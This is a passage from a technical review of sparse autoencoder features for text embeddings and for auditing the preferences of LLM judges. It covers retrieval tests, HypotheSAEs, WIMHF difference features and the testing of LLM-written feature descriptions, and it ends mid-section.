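Shin and Kim ran a query about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery. When they set a feature for industrial safety to zero, the original top result dropped to ninth, and sentences about changes to rules and permits moved up.

Park and colleagues measured how much worse search gets when the rebuilt embeddings replace the originals. Their main measure scores a search 1 if the first relevant passage is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second place, and so on, down to 0 if it is below tenth place. The average fell from 0.411 to 0.328 with 32 active features, and to 0.371 with 128. The share of relevant passages found among the first 1,000 results fell much less, from 0.986 to 0.964 with 32 features and 0.980 with 128. The features evidently preserve a passage's broad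 content better than the details that separate the best match from a good one. This is a concern for audits, because two answers to the same question are often very similar.

In another test, people saw the labels and activations of one passage's features and had to pick that passage out of ten. They succeeded for 94.3% of 600 passages. However, the other nine were chosen at random, so knowing the subject would often have been enough. For one passage about incomes and prices in the 1960s, the most active feature was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960", a label that would rule out nearly any random alternative.

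Park and colleagues also searched with the features alone, treating each feature as a word in the text. This method scored 0.368 on the same measure, twice as high as BM25, a standard word-matching method, which scored 0.183. SPLADE, a neural method that adds related words to each text, scored 0.340, but it did better than the features on one of the two other test sets.

### Features from a reader model

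The name "SAE embedding" also refers to a different method, which doesn't use text embeddings. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass each text through a language model, which they call the reader. An SAE decomposes the reader's internal state at every token (a word or part of a word) into features. They keep each feature's highest activation in the text. Their reader was Llama 3.3 70B, with a 65,536-feature SAE that Goodfire had trained on chat data.

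Suppose a feature for congratulations activates at 0.9 on the first word of the warm answer to the nervous new employee and at zero on every other word. Taking the maximum gives the whole answer a value of 0.9, so one word is enough for the feature to register. An answer with five congratulations and the same peak would also get 0.9, because the maximum discards how often the feature occurs and where. A text embedding may retain little information about a detail that occupies one word, and an SAE cannot recover what the embedding model dropped.

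The two methods also need different amounts of compute and data. Embedding a text takes little compute, but training an SAE on one's own embeddings takes a large collection of texts. The reader method runs a large model over every text, but a ready-made SAE needs no further training. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses ready-made SAEs to study data from economics, such as free-text survey answers, and needs only several hundred texts. Each of his examples took about an hour on one A100, a processor for AI work. He warns that the labels supplied with these SAEs usually describe features poorly on new kinds of text, and has a language model write new ones from the texts being studied.

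Testing so many features on so few texts risks false discoveries. With 10,000 features and the usual 5% threshold, about 500 would pass even if none were related to the outcome. Carlson's procedure limits the probability of making more than a chosen number of false discoveries across all the features.

Jiang and colleagues tried their method on four tasks. The first was to describe how sets of texts differ, by comparing how often each feature is active in them. On sets with known differences in film genre or tone, GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, and the ratings averaged 0.75 and 0.8 out of 1. The method also showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. Asking language models to propose the differences directly used two to eight times as many tokens and tended to find smaller differences.

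The second task was to find features that unexpectedly occur together. The researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the combinations, while whether a language model reading the same texts found them depended on the order of the texts. The method also linked mathematical prompts to responses containing "I hope it is correct" in the training data of Tulu-3, a chat model. Tests with new prompts confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and used it even in answers to some coding questions.

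For the third task, clustering, Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary text embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time. The features related to reasoning, used alone, grouped them by how they explained their steps. These new groups were no more distinct than the ordinary ones. A language model working from descriptions alone assigned 55–75% of solutions to the right group, compared with 42–98% for the groups from ordinary embeddings.

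The fourth task was searching for texts by a property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a text embedding returned a document about repetitive loops, while the SAE features returned one that repeated itself. Across six collections, the features generally matched or beat the alternatives, and they did best on texts similar to the chat data used to train the SAE. The example suggests that audits using text embeddings may fail to distinguish an answer that apologises from an answer about apologies.

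### SAEs as topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that all such features are best understood as themes. They start from a model of how an embedding x might arise. As in an ordinary topic model, each text has shares θ₁, …, θ_K of K topics, and its embedding is the sum of many small contributions. Each contribution picks a topic with a probability equal to its share, takes that topic's direction, and gives it a random strength. With many contributions, the embedding becomes

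x = s(θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂ + … + θ_K d_K) + noise,

where s is the total strength. Setting a₁ = sθ₁, a₂ = sθ₂ and so on gives amounts that are never negative and have no fixed total, just like an SAE's activations. The most probable amounts for a given embedding are those that minimise

‖x − (a₁d₁ + … + a_K d_K)‖² / 2σ² + β(a₁ + … + a_K).

The first term follows from assuming normally distributed noise with variance σ². The second follows from assuming that larger total strengths are exponentially less likely, at a rate β. Multiplying everything by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with an L1 penalty, where λ = 2σ²β. Girrbach and Akata derive TopK and BatchTopK similarly, but assume a fixed limit on the number of topics instead of many small contributions.

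The derivation depends on strong assumptions, such as that the strengths of different topics are independent, which they rarely are in real texts. One step is also loose, because Girrbach and Akata treat κ, a number proportional to the average total strength, as large to simplify the model, but then set it to 1 to get the L1 penalty. The resemblance between the two kinds of model is therefore informative, but they are not exactly equivalent.

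Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are components that jointly describe a text, and that single features may be poor controls for steering a model. Building on the first conclusion, they attach a list of typical words to each feature and merge similar features into broader topics. These topics were more coherent than those from strong competing methods, on both text and images. The word "topic" is awkward for a feature such as "Critique or refutation of theories", but the formula only requires a direction, so a feature can represent a text's manner as well as its subject.

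The search experiments don't contradict the second half of the conclusion. A search program compares directions, so adding a direction to the query changes the results. Steering a language model is harder because a change to one internal state has to persist through many further steps of computation to affect the text.

### Discovering concepts that predict an outcome

HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses features to explain an outcome, such as how many readers a headline attracts. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes its three steps. The researcher trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the features that predict the outcome, and has a language model describe those features in words. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. An audit of a judge can follow the same steps,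 with the judge's choice as the outcome.

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with selecting embedding coordinates directly, prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic models, and counts of short word sequences. HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these methods, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Peng and colleagues use this result to support a broader claim, that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an auditor may know what reassurance is without knowing that a judge favours it.

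The distinction is meant to explain why SAEs have done badly in some large tests. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the language model's internal states directly on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found four methods that detected them better than SAEs, including logistic regression and asking a language model. Prompting and further training were also better than SAEs at making a model bring up a given concept.

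Peng and colleagues argue that a classifier for a known concept has less information to use when it uses a reconstruction instead of the original. Someone who can already name a concept can ask a language model to look for it. But these simpler methods don't produce a list of concepts to consider, which an auditor needs if they don't yet suspect a particular preference.

SAEs have sometimes done well even when someone names the concept first, as in the search edits by O'Neill and colleagues and the search by property that Jiang and colleagues tested. The failures also came from SAEs on the internal states of language models, whereas HypotheSAEs uses text embeddings, so the two groups of studies differ in more than whether the concept was known. Peng and colleagues accept that newer results on known concepts are more favourable, and present their claim as being about where SAEs help most.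 Movva co-wrote both HypotheSAEs and the position paper, so part of the favourable evidence isn't independent of the argument.

Their most useful point for audits is that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once a feature has led researchers to a concept, people or a language model can label the texts for that concept directly and test it against the outcome, without using the activations again. If a warmth feature misses half of the warm answers, direct labels can still show whether the judge favours warmth. This test can also expose a false discovery, but it doesn't help when a feature is so unreliable that it never predicts the judge's choices, because nobody will select that feature and its concept will go untested.

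## Difference features: describing how two answers differ

A pairwise judge compares two answers, so an audit needs features that describe how the answers differ. Researchers can get these features by subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's and training an SAE on the differences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called WIMHF, for human preference data. Wedgwood and colleagues then applied it to LLM judges.

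### Subtracting one answer from the other

For answers A and B with embeddings e_A and e_B, the input to the SAE is e_Δ = e_A − e_B. If each embedding is roughly an offset plus a sum of directions, then

e_Δ ≈ (f₁ᴬ − f₁ᴮ)d₁ + (f₂ᴬ − f₂ᴮ)d₂ + …

The offset cancels because it is the same for every text. So does anything that both answers contain in equal amounts. In a slightly fuller version of the invented example, both answers to the nervous new employee also contain a direction for new jobs:

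| Direction | Warm answer | Dry answer | Warm − dry | Dry − warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New jobs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reassurance | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Congratulations | 0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Short instructions | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the embedding of answer B from the embedding of answer A removes the subject they share and leaves how they differ. A feature of an SAE trained on these differences is called a difference feature. Its activation is positive when A has more of the quality the feature represents and negative when B has more.

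Another way to compare two answers is to run an SAE trained on single texts on each answer and subtract the activations, but many of its features would represent topics, which the two answers usually share. Movva and colleagues also tried predicting people's choices from the two embeddings concatenated, which worked worse than using their difference.

Subtraction discards the overall level of a quality. If answer A has a warmth of 0.9 and answer B has 0.5, the difference is +0.4, the same as if they had 0.4 and 0. A judge might penalise an answer with no warmth but ignore any warmth beyond a minimum, and the difference alone could not show this. Two equally warm answers give an activation of zero, as do two answers with no warmth, but Movva and colleagues interpret zero as absence from both answers.

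### Positive and negative activations

An ordinary SAE can't use negative activations, because ReLU replaces them with zero. In the example, the −0.4 for short instructions would become zero, as if neither answer contained any. Movva and colleagues found that SAEs with ReLU instead learned redundant pairs of features, one for a concept's presence in A and another for its presence in B. If all 32 features in a dictionary were paired this way, they would cover only 16 distinct differences.

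The solution, given in the paper's appendix, is to replace ReLU with the identity function, which leaves every score unchanged. BatchTopK must then rank scores by absolute value, because otherwise it would discard the most negative ones first.

Other researchers have proposed signed activations for SAEs on the internal states of models. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how SAEs without them commonly split one signed amount into two non-negative features. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so that one feature can hold two opposite concepts, and reports better results than TopK and JumpReLU on four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that signs effectively double a dictionary's capacity. In that paper's tests, however, AbsTopK reconstructed the states of a small language model and an image model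 less well than TopK, possibly because of differences in training. The case for signs is stronger for differences between answers, because swapping A and B reverses the sign of every difference.

Swapping the answers should therefore flip the sign of every activation, but the SAE's design doesn't guarantee it. If a feature's encoder row is w and its constant is b, its score is w·e_Δ + b in one order and −w·e_Δ + b in the other, so the flip is exact only if b is zero. With w·e_Δ = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the scores are 0.7 and −0.5. A threshold of 0.6 on the absolute value would make the feature active in one order and inactive in the other. An auditor can check whether the scores flip exactly by encoding each pair in both orders.

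Both research teams decide at random which answer is A. This makes each kind of difference about equally common in both directions, which should keep b small. It also keeps a feature's sign from being a proxy for the answer's position.

A feature's sign is arbitrary, because reversing both its direction and its activation gives the same reconstruction. Some features therefore describe an absence, such as "doesn't emphasize tech solutions". A negative activation on that feature means that answer A emphasizes technology more than answer B does.

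### Measurable and expressed preferences

WIMHF treats a preference dataset as the product of three steps:

Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Someone writes a question p, one or more models write two answers, r_A and r_B, and a person or an LLM judge picks one. The label y is 1 if A won and 0 if B won.

The first two steps identify measurable preferences, which are the features that vary between the two answers, whether or not anyone cares about them. In an example from Movva and colleagues, if the two answers in every pair are both secular or both traditional, the labels can't be used to tell which values people prefer. Expressed preferences are the features that predict the label. In an audit, the difference features describe what is measurable, and a difference feature associated with the judge's choices is a preference axis.

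To find expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression for each difference feature:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the activation and ℓ is the difference in word count. A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to win when length is held constant. Because each regression contains only one feature, the regressions can attribute the same effect to two features that usually occur together.

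Because the SAE needs no labels, developers can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to judge it. Movva and colleagues also include tied pairs when training the SAE but exclude them from the regressions.

The split is especially convenient for comparing judges, because the questions and answers can stay the same while the labels change. Wedgwood and colleagues used one set of features for human annotators and three LLM judges, so differences in their expressed preferences can't come from seeing different answers. But if the answers hardly ever differ in some quality, finding no preference for it is almost no evidence that the judge lacks one.

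### PRISM and Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues illustrate this dependence on the answers with two datasets of human choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. Participants in both received the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 models, with a setting that makes outputs more random. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers at a time and was instructed to express diverse values.

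These are some of the difference features that resulted, with the share of pairs in which each was active:

| Dataset | Difference feature | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question | 27% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | 20% |
| PRISM | Avoids the phrase "As an AI" | 11% |
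| Community Alignment | Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | 27% |
| Community Alignment | Promotes traditional, cautious choices | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on luxury and exclusivity | 10% |

PRISM's answers differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ mostly in content. PRISM also has some content features, for abortion, religion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and Community Alignment has a style feature for prose instead of lists. None of the 31 Community Alignment features with reliable descriptions is about refusing, so an audit that used only this dataset would be unlikely to discover that a judge favours refusals.

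Movva and colleagues plausibly attribute the contrast to how the answers were generated. But they also mention that PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious topics, and questions on such topics would probably produce more refusals however the answers were sampled.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained similar SAEs on the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. They grouped answer pairs by how well reward models predicted the human choice with and without that pair in their training data, then looked for features typical of each group. The PRISM groups were easy to tell apart. One contained long, neutral, compliant answers, and another very short ones. The Community Alignment groups were much harder to tell apart, probably because all the answers came from the same model and differed more subtly.

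Using many models also has a drawback, because a difference in style may reveal which model wrote an answer. Verhoeven and colleagues found that in PRISM the identity of the answering model was among the strongest predictors of how reward models performed. The feature for "As an AI" may partly separate models that use the phrase from models that don't. If a judge appears to prefer answers without the phrase, it may be responding to something else about the models that use it.

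### A dictionary of 32 features

Movva and colleagues use 32 features for every dataset, with an average of four active per pair. They train a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE with sizes of 8 and 32, so the first eight features should capture the broadest differences. Wedgwood and colleagues keep these settings.

Most SAEs expand their input, but this one compresses 1,536 coordinates into 32 features, so the superposition argument for large dictionaries does not apply. The 32 directions span at most 32 dimensions, and the decoder cannot reproduce any part of a difference that lies outside them. PCA with 32 axes gives the lowest squared error of any 32-dimensional reconstruction, so the SAE cannot beat it at reconstruction. Movva and colleagues prefer the SAE because its features are much easier to describe.

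They justify the small dictionary by noting that answers to the same question differ in few ways. An SAE on a language model's internal states may need tens of thousands of features to cover all the concepts in its training texts, but most of those concepts never distinguish two answers to the same question.

An SAE with a small dictionary has to combine some differences into a single feature. Suppose that reassurance and congratulations usually occur together and that their directions are perpendicular. The SAE may learn one direction for warmth that combines them in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4. The warm answer gets an activation of √(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.72 relative to the dry one. In another pair, where the answers differ only by 0.4 of congratulations, the activation is about 0.22. If reassurance makes the judge more likely to choose an answer and congratulations have no effect, the regression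 will still show a preference for warmth.

Difference features can also miss small or rare differences, because training reduces the average squared error and so favours differences that are large or common. A difference found in one pair in a thousand is unlikely to get a feature, however strongly it affects the judge. Some features are still fairly rare. The one for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict was active in only 2% of PRISM pairs. On average, each feature is active in 4/32 = 12.5% of pairs, or about 3,500 of the 27,734 in the judge audit, which is plenty for estimating its association with the verdicts.

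For the conference version of *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries of 16 to 128 features on seven datasets. The share of features that were distinct and had reliable descriptions fell from 39.3% with 32 features to 29.2% with 128. Larger dictionaries didn't predict people's choices better. Movva and colleagues conclude that most of the extra features are redundant.

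Yet by those percentages, the number of usable features rose from about 13 to about 37. These figures are rough, since the same paper elsewhere counts 18 usable features for a dictionary of 32. On Community Alignment, the number of distinct features rose from 24 to 72. Some of the added features are presumably narrower versions of those in the smaller dictionary, but an auditor may need a narrow feature. Movva and colleagues call the dictionary size a judgment call. They suggest more features for varied datasets, and more active features per pair for long answers.

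Wedgwood and colleagues also trained an SAE with 128 features, then used Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero, to select the 32 that best predicted a judge's verdicts. This improved predictions only slightly. The method also selects features separately for each judge, which makes the judges harder to compare.

### One SAE for several datasets

WIMHF trains a separate SAE for each dataset, so that the features fit the ways its answers differ. Feature 7 in one dataset is therefore unrelated to feature 7 in another. To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues had to pick some concepts and ask a language model which answer in each pair showed more of each concept, for 10,000 pairs per dataset.

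Wedgwood and colleagues instead trained one SAE on Community Alignment, PRISM and a set of conversations from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. They argue that human datasets have different annotators with different preferences, but an LLM judge is the same evaluator throughout, so pooling the data should make discovery more efficient and its results easier to transfer.

This argument supports pooling the verdicts better than it supports pooling the SAE's training data. One dictionary suits several datasets if their answers differ in similar ways, regardless of the judge. PRISM and Community Alignment suggest that they often don't. In a joint SAE, the differences specific to each dataset must share the same 32 features.

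The counts are consistent with some loss. The joint SAE had 18 features with reliable descriptions, while the separate SAEs that Movva and colleagues trained had 31 for Community Alignment, 23 for PRISM and 22 for LMArena. Many of those 76 features overlap, and the two teams tested descriptions differently, so the real loss is smaller than the difference between 76 and 18.

Pooling the verdicts can hide preferences too, even with a single judge. A judge may favour jokes in casual conversations and penalise them in serious ones. If the two effects are equally large and equally common, the pooled regression will show no preference for jokes. Fitting the regression separately for each dataset, with the same joint features, would reveal the reversal if the casual and serious conversations are in different datasets.

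### Leaving out the question

The difference SAE receives the answers without the question. Movva and colleagues found that adding the question did not consistently improve predictions of people's choices. They suggest this is because answers often repeat the question's important details. For example, an answer might begin by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000.

Adding the question on its own is also unlikely to help much, because when the answers are labeled A and B at random, the question alone gives no information about which one people preferred. It can help only in combination with the answers, for example by showing which one is relevant. In the 2026 version, terms combining the embeddings of question and answer raised the average ROC-AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726, but on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, they raised ROC-AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

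Comparing two answers without the question hides preferences that depend on the question. Suppose a judge is 20 percentage points more likely to choose the warmer answer when the user sounds nervous, and 20 points less likely when the user sounds calm. If there are equal numbers of nervous and calm users, the two effects cancel and warmth seems irrelevant.

The same omission can make a reasonable preference look like a bias. One Community Alignment user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. One answer recommended a classic tuxedo, while the other began with sustainability and suggested renting or buying second-hand. The sustainability feature doesn't record whether the user wanted environmental advice. Such answers may have a low win rate because they were off topic, rather than because the judge dislikes sustainability.

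Feature descriptions can obscure this limitation, because the language model that writes them is given the questions. One LMArena feature is described as "doesn't follow single-word ('Yes'/'No') answer instruction". The SAE had no access to any instruction, so the activation probably reflects a contrast between one-word and longer answers.

Verhoeven and colleagues used a language model to embed each answer together with its question. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's removes whatever the question contributes equally to both, but it can preserve differences in how the answers relate to the question.

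### Removing questions with a correct answer

Both teams also removed questions that have an objectively correct answer. On such questions, correctness may determine most choices, and a text embedding is unlikely to represent it. For example, "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 418" are almost the same text, but only the first is correct. No single direction in embeddings of the answers alone could represent correctness, because whether 418 is correct depends on the question.

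Wedgwood and colleagues had a language model decide which questions to keep. Its instructions were to keep requests for opinions, advice or creative writing, and to reject those calling for calculations, definitions, technical explanations or factual information. (The appendix to *What's In My Human Feedback?* describes the equivalent step as removing the subjective questions, which contradicts the main text and is presumably a slip.)

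This filter excludes much of what people use judges for, including grading code and factual answers. It also excludes a serious bias, in which a judge picks a confident or well-formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one. A judge that prefers formatted answers to advice questions might have a weaker preference on arithmetic, where it can check the result, or the preference might persist and cause errors. To find out, an auditor would need correctness labels from another source and could add them to the regression alongside the difference features.

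Wedgwood and colleagues also kept only English conversations and only the first exchange of each. Their audit therefore can't show how judges treat an answer that contradicts a previous one or fails to account for what the user said earlier.

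## Putting a feature into words and testing the words

An SAE produces numbered features without names. For the warm and dry answers to the nervous new employee, it might output 0.72 for feature 7 and zero for most of the others, with no indication that feature 7 is related to warmth. A person could read dozens of answer pairs per feature and write down what they have in common, but researchers usually give this work to language models. One model, the writer, proposes a description. Another, the grader, applies it to examples the writer didn't see, and the researchers compare the grader's judgments with the feature's activations. Bills and colleagues used this procedure in 2023 to describe the neurons of a language model, and studies of text embeddings have since adapted it.

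### Writing the description

Movva and colleagues give the writer five answer pairs (A and B) with large activations, and the questions. They tell the writer that A and B differ along the same axis in every pair, and that the writer must name that axis as an attribute of A. If A is comforting and B is a list of tasks in all five pairs, the writer might return "offers reassurance instead of practical steps". If every B discusses the environment and no A does, the description should be "does not discuss the environment".

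The instructions rule out vague praise such as "is helpful" and comparatives such as "more", because the description must name a property that a single answer could have. This makes the description easier to apply, but a difference feature is a matter of degree. The feature can be active even when both answers offer reassurance, if one offers a little and the other a lot.

Wedgwood and colleagues use the same instructions with the five pairs that have the largest absolute activations. Some of these activations may be negative, which means B has more of the quality. The answers in such a pair must be swapped before the writer reads them, or the examples will contradict one another. The paper doesn't mention this step.

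The writer used by O'Neill and colleagues lists the concepts that the active abstracts share, removes any that also occur in the inactive ones, and summarises the simplest remaining explanation in at most eight words. Telling it to use Occam's razor improved the results significantly. The writers in the two studies of answer pairs get no inactive examples, which makes it harder for them to rule out descriptions that are too general.

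### Three versions of the test

Fidelity is the match between the grader's answers and the activations. The three studies measure it differently:

| | Abstracts (O'Neill) | Human preferences (WIMHF) | LLM judges (Wedgwood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active examples for the writer | The five most active abstracts | Five pairs from the top 5% of values | The five pairs with the largest absolute activations |
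| Descriptions tried | One | Five, keeping the best | One |
| Writer and grader | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini |
| Test examples | Three active and three inactive abstracts | 300 random pairs where the feature is active | 100 random pairs with large activations |
| Grader's answer | Confidence from −1 to +1 | A, B or neither | A, B or neither |
| Comparison | Correlation with active or inactive | Correlation with the signed activation | Permutation test |

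The first two use the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the activation on example i, mᵢ is the grader's mark, and ā and m̄ are their averages. The correlation is 1 when the marks rise in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 when the two have no linear relation.

O'Neill and colleagues set a to +1 if the feature is active on an abstract and −1 if it isn't. Their median correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy. The correlations were higher in SAEs with fewer features and fewer active at once, probably because coarser features are easier to name. The label "Critique or refutation of theories" scored above 0.99.

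The medians summarise thousands of features, but each label's score is rough. With six abstracts, a correlation of 0.8 just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The inactive abstracts are also chosen at random, so most are easy to reject.

Another experiment suggests that this test is coarse. O'Neill and colleagues took eight machine-learning features from an astronomy SAE and replaced each label with that of the most similar feature in a machine-learning SAE. The correlation fell by only 0.07 on average, although the average cosine similarity between the paired directions was just 0.59. For "Transformers", it didn't fall at all, even though the paired directions were 60 degrees apart. The researchers take the small average drop as evidence that both SAEs learned some of the same features, but it could equally mean that the test can't distinguish neighbouring concepts.

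In WIMHF, the grader gives a mark of +1 if the description applies more to A, −1 if it applies more to B, and 0 if it applies to neither. Even a grader that is always right will score below 1, because the activations vary in size and the marks don't. For example, six correct marks on activations of ±0.2, ±0.4 and ±0.9 give a correlation of 0.86. Movva and colleagues point out that a low score may also mean that the feature has no clear meaning, the description is poor, or the grader is unreliable.

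Wedgwood and colleagues use a permutation test. It measures the association between marks and activations, then shuffles the activations among the pairs many times and measures the association after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an association at least as strong as the original. Suppose there are ten pairs, five positive and five negative, and the grader marks all ten correctly. There are 252 ways to arrange five positives and five negatives, and only one matches all ten marks, so p is 1/252, or about 0.004. The paper doesn't say which measure of association the test uses, so readers can't work out how strong a match a description needs to pass.

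Their grader also reads the two answers without the question. For a feature described as fulfilling a "potentially sensitive request instead of refusing", the grader can usually recognise the refusal but has to infer from the answers whether the request was sensitive.

### The threshold for passing

Both studies of answer pairs run 32 tests per SAE, one for each feature. If all 32 descriptions were meaningless, an average of 1.6 would still pass at a 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. This keeps the chance of any false pass at 5% or less.

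The correction makes passing by luck unlikely, but a weak match can still pass if there are enough examples. For a correlation r over n pairs, the standard test computes

t = r√((n − 2) / (1 − r²)).

With 300 pairs, the p-value falls below 0.0016 once the correlation r reaches about 0.18 (t ≈ 3.19). The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that a linear fit explains, and 0.18² is about 0.03. A WIMHF description can therefore pass when the grader's marks explain about 3% of the variance in the activations.

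In a simplified case, activations are +1 or −1 equally often, and the grader always picks A or B. A correlation of 0.18 then means that the grader is right on 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A description can therefore be statistically significant, meaning better than chance, without being very accurate.

Many descriptions probably score well above the minimum, but Movva and colleagues call every description that passes "high-fidelity". Their tables give each feature's effect on people's choices and how often it is active, but not its correlation, so a reader can't tell a description that scored 0.2 from one that scored 0.8.

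Choosing the best of five descriptions improves the wording but also gives each feature five chances to pass. The correction, as the paper describes it, counts only the features. Counting all 160 descriptions would raise the correlation needed to pass to about 0.21. The best description's score is probably also a little too high, because the researchers appear to choose and test it on the same pairs.

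### Testing only on large activations

A description is easiest to apply where the feature is most active, because the two answers differ most clearly there. Suppose a grader using the description "offers reassurance" picks the right answer in 95% of the pairs in the strongest tenth of activations, but in only 55% of the rest. A test on all the active pairs then gives 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 55% = 59% agreement, compared with 95% on the strongest tenth alone. If only the sign of each activation counts, the correlation is 0.18 on all the active pairs, which is borderline, and 0.90 on the strongest tenth, which is an easy pass.

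The real gap would be smaller in WIMHF, because its correlation uses the size of each activation and so gives more weight to the strong ones. The smaller sample used by Wedgwood and colleagues also makes their test harder in one respect, because with 100 pairs a correlation would have to reach about 0.31 to pass the same threshold. This hardly matters for a description that scores 0.90 on the test pairs.

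Wedgwood and colleagues test descriptions only on pairs with large activations, but they measure preferences on every pair in which the feature is active. They report each preference as a Δ win-rate, the change in an answer's predicted chance of being chosen when a difference feature flips from negative to positive, with answer length held fixed. The calculation ignores the size of the activation, so a faint difference counts as much as a strong one. In the invented case, the description would be barely better than a guess for nine tenths of the pairs behind a reported preference for reassurance. WIMHF uses a similar calculation but draws its 300 test pairs from all the pairs in which the feature is active.

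### Checks with people

Movva and colleagues also compared their features with explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for why they preferred an answer. WIMHF did not use these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the features active on that pair (four on average). It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features.

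One annotator liked an answer about the Italian Riviera for its "helpful and practical tips", which matched a feature for concrete suggestions. Another praised a plot outline as the most structured answer, but the outline's top feature was about time management, presumably because each scene had a length in minutes. GPT-5 counted this as a mismatch.

The gap of 27 percentage points is good evidence that the descriptions, taken together, pick out differences that people notice. It is weak evidence about any single description, and the 33.3% shows that many explanations are general enough to match something by luck. The check also can't detect a description with the wrong sign, because its instructions count an annotator who liked a discussion of AI as a match for "does not discuss AI". Such an error would reverse the preference that an audit reports. A mismatch doesn't prove that a description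 is wrong, because people often give brief or incomplete reasons for their choices.

In a second check, three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features. These were the ten features most strongly associated with people's choices in each of five datasets, minus three that were no longer significant when considered alongside the others. By the median of the three ratings, all 47 features were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

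"Interpretable" here meant that the concept was clear and that the rater could easily decide whether an answer contained it. A description can meet this standard and still be wrong about its feature. For example, "offers reassurance" would be just as clear if feature 7 responded to exclamation marks. The ratings therefore show that the wording is usable, but evidence that it fits the activations must come from the fidelity test. Movva and colleagues describe the rating exercise as a basic "sniff test".

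### Language models as both writer and grader

Language models both write and grade the descriptions. In all three studies, both models come from OpenAI, so they may make the same mistakes, and the grading model may approve a description that is wrong.

A description passes only if the grader's marks match the activations, which the SAE computes without either model, so agreement between the writer and the grader isn't enough. If the writer invents a pattern, it won't help the grader tell which answer has the higher activation, even if the grader would have invented the same pattern.

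A wrong description can still pass if both models share a misreading that matches the feature. Suppose both treat long answers as warm, and feature 7 responds to length. The writer calls the feature "warm", the grader marks the longer answer as warmer, and the description passes. A person reading the audit would then wrongly conclude that the judge favours kindness. Checking the description against activations wouldn't catch the error, because the description predicts them well when a model applies it. Someone would have to give the same pairs to human graders, and none of the three studies did this.

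The scores also depend on which models are used. O'Neill and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 astronomy features, using each as both labeller and grader. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the grader, the scores were similar whichever model had written the labels. But the correlations were considerably lower than with GPT-4o as grader, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely expressed strong confidence. Its yes-or-no answers were only moderately worse. Correlations from studies with different graders are therefore hard to compare.

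Comparisons between features under the same grader may be more robust. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that, in SAEs on the internal states of language models, the features accounting for the largest share of activation were harder to describe than the others. The gap remained on average when they combined two writers with two graders on six SAEs.

In the judge audit, GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions and was also one of the three judges. It may describe differences in the same terms it uses to evaluate answers, and it may omit a difference that affects its verdicts but doesn't appear in its explanations. A simple check would be to have another company's model write the descriptions.

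### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

Five extreme examples can easily give a misleading picture of a feature. A typical feature in the judge audit is active on thousands of pairs, but the writer sees only the five where it is strongest. If all five happen to concern job interviews, the writer may describe a feature for reassurance as one about interviews.

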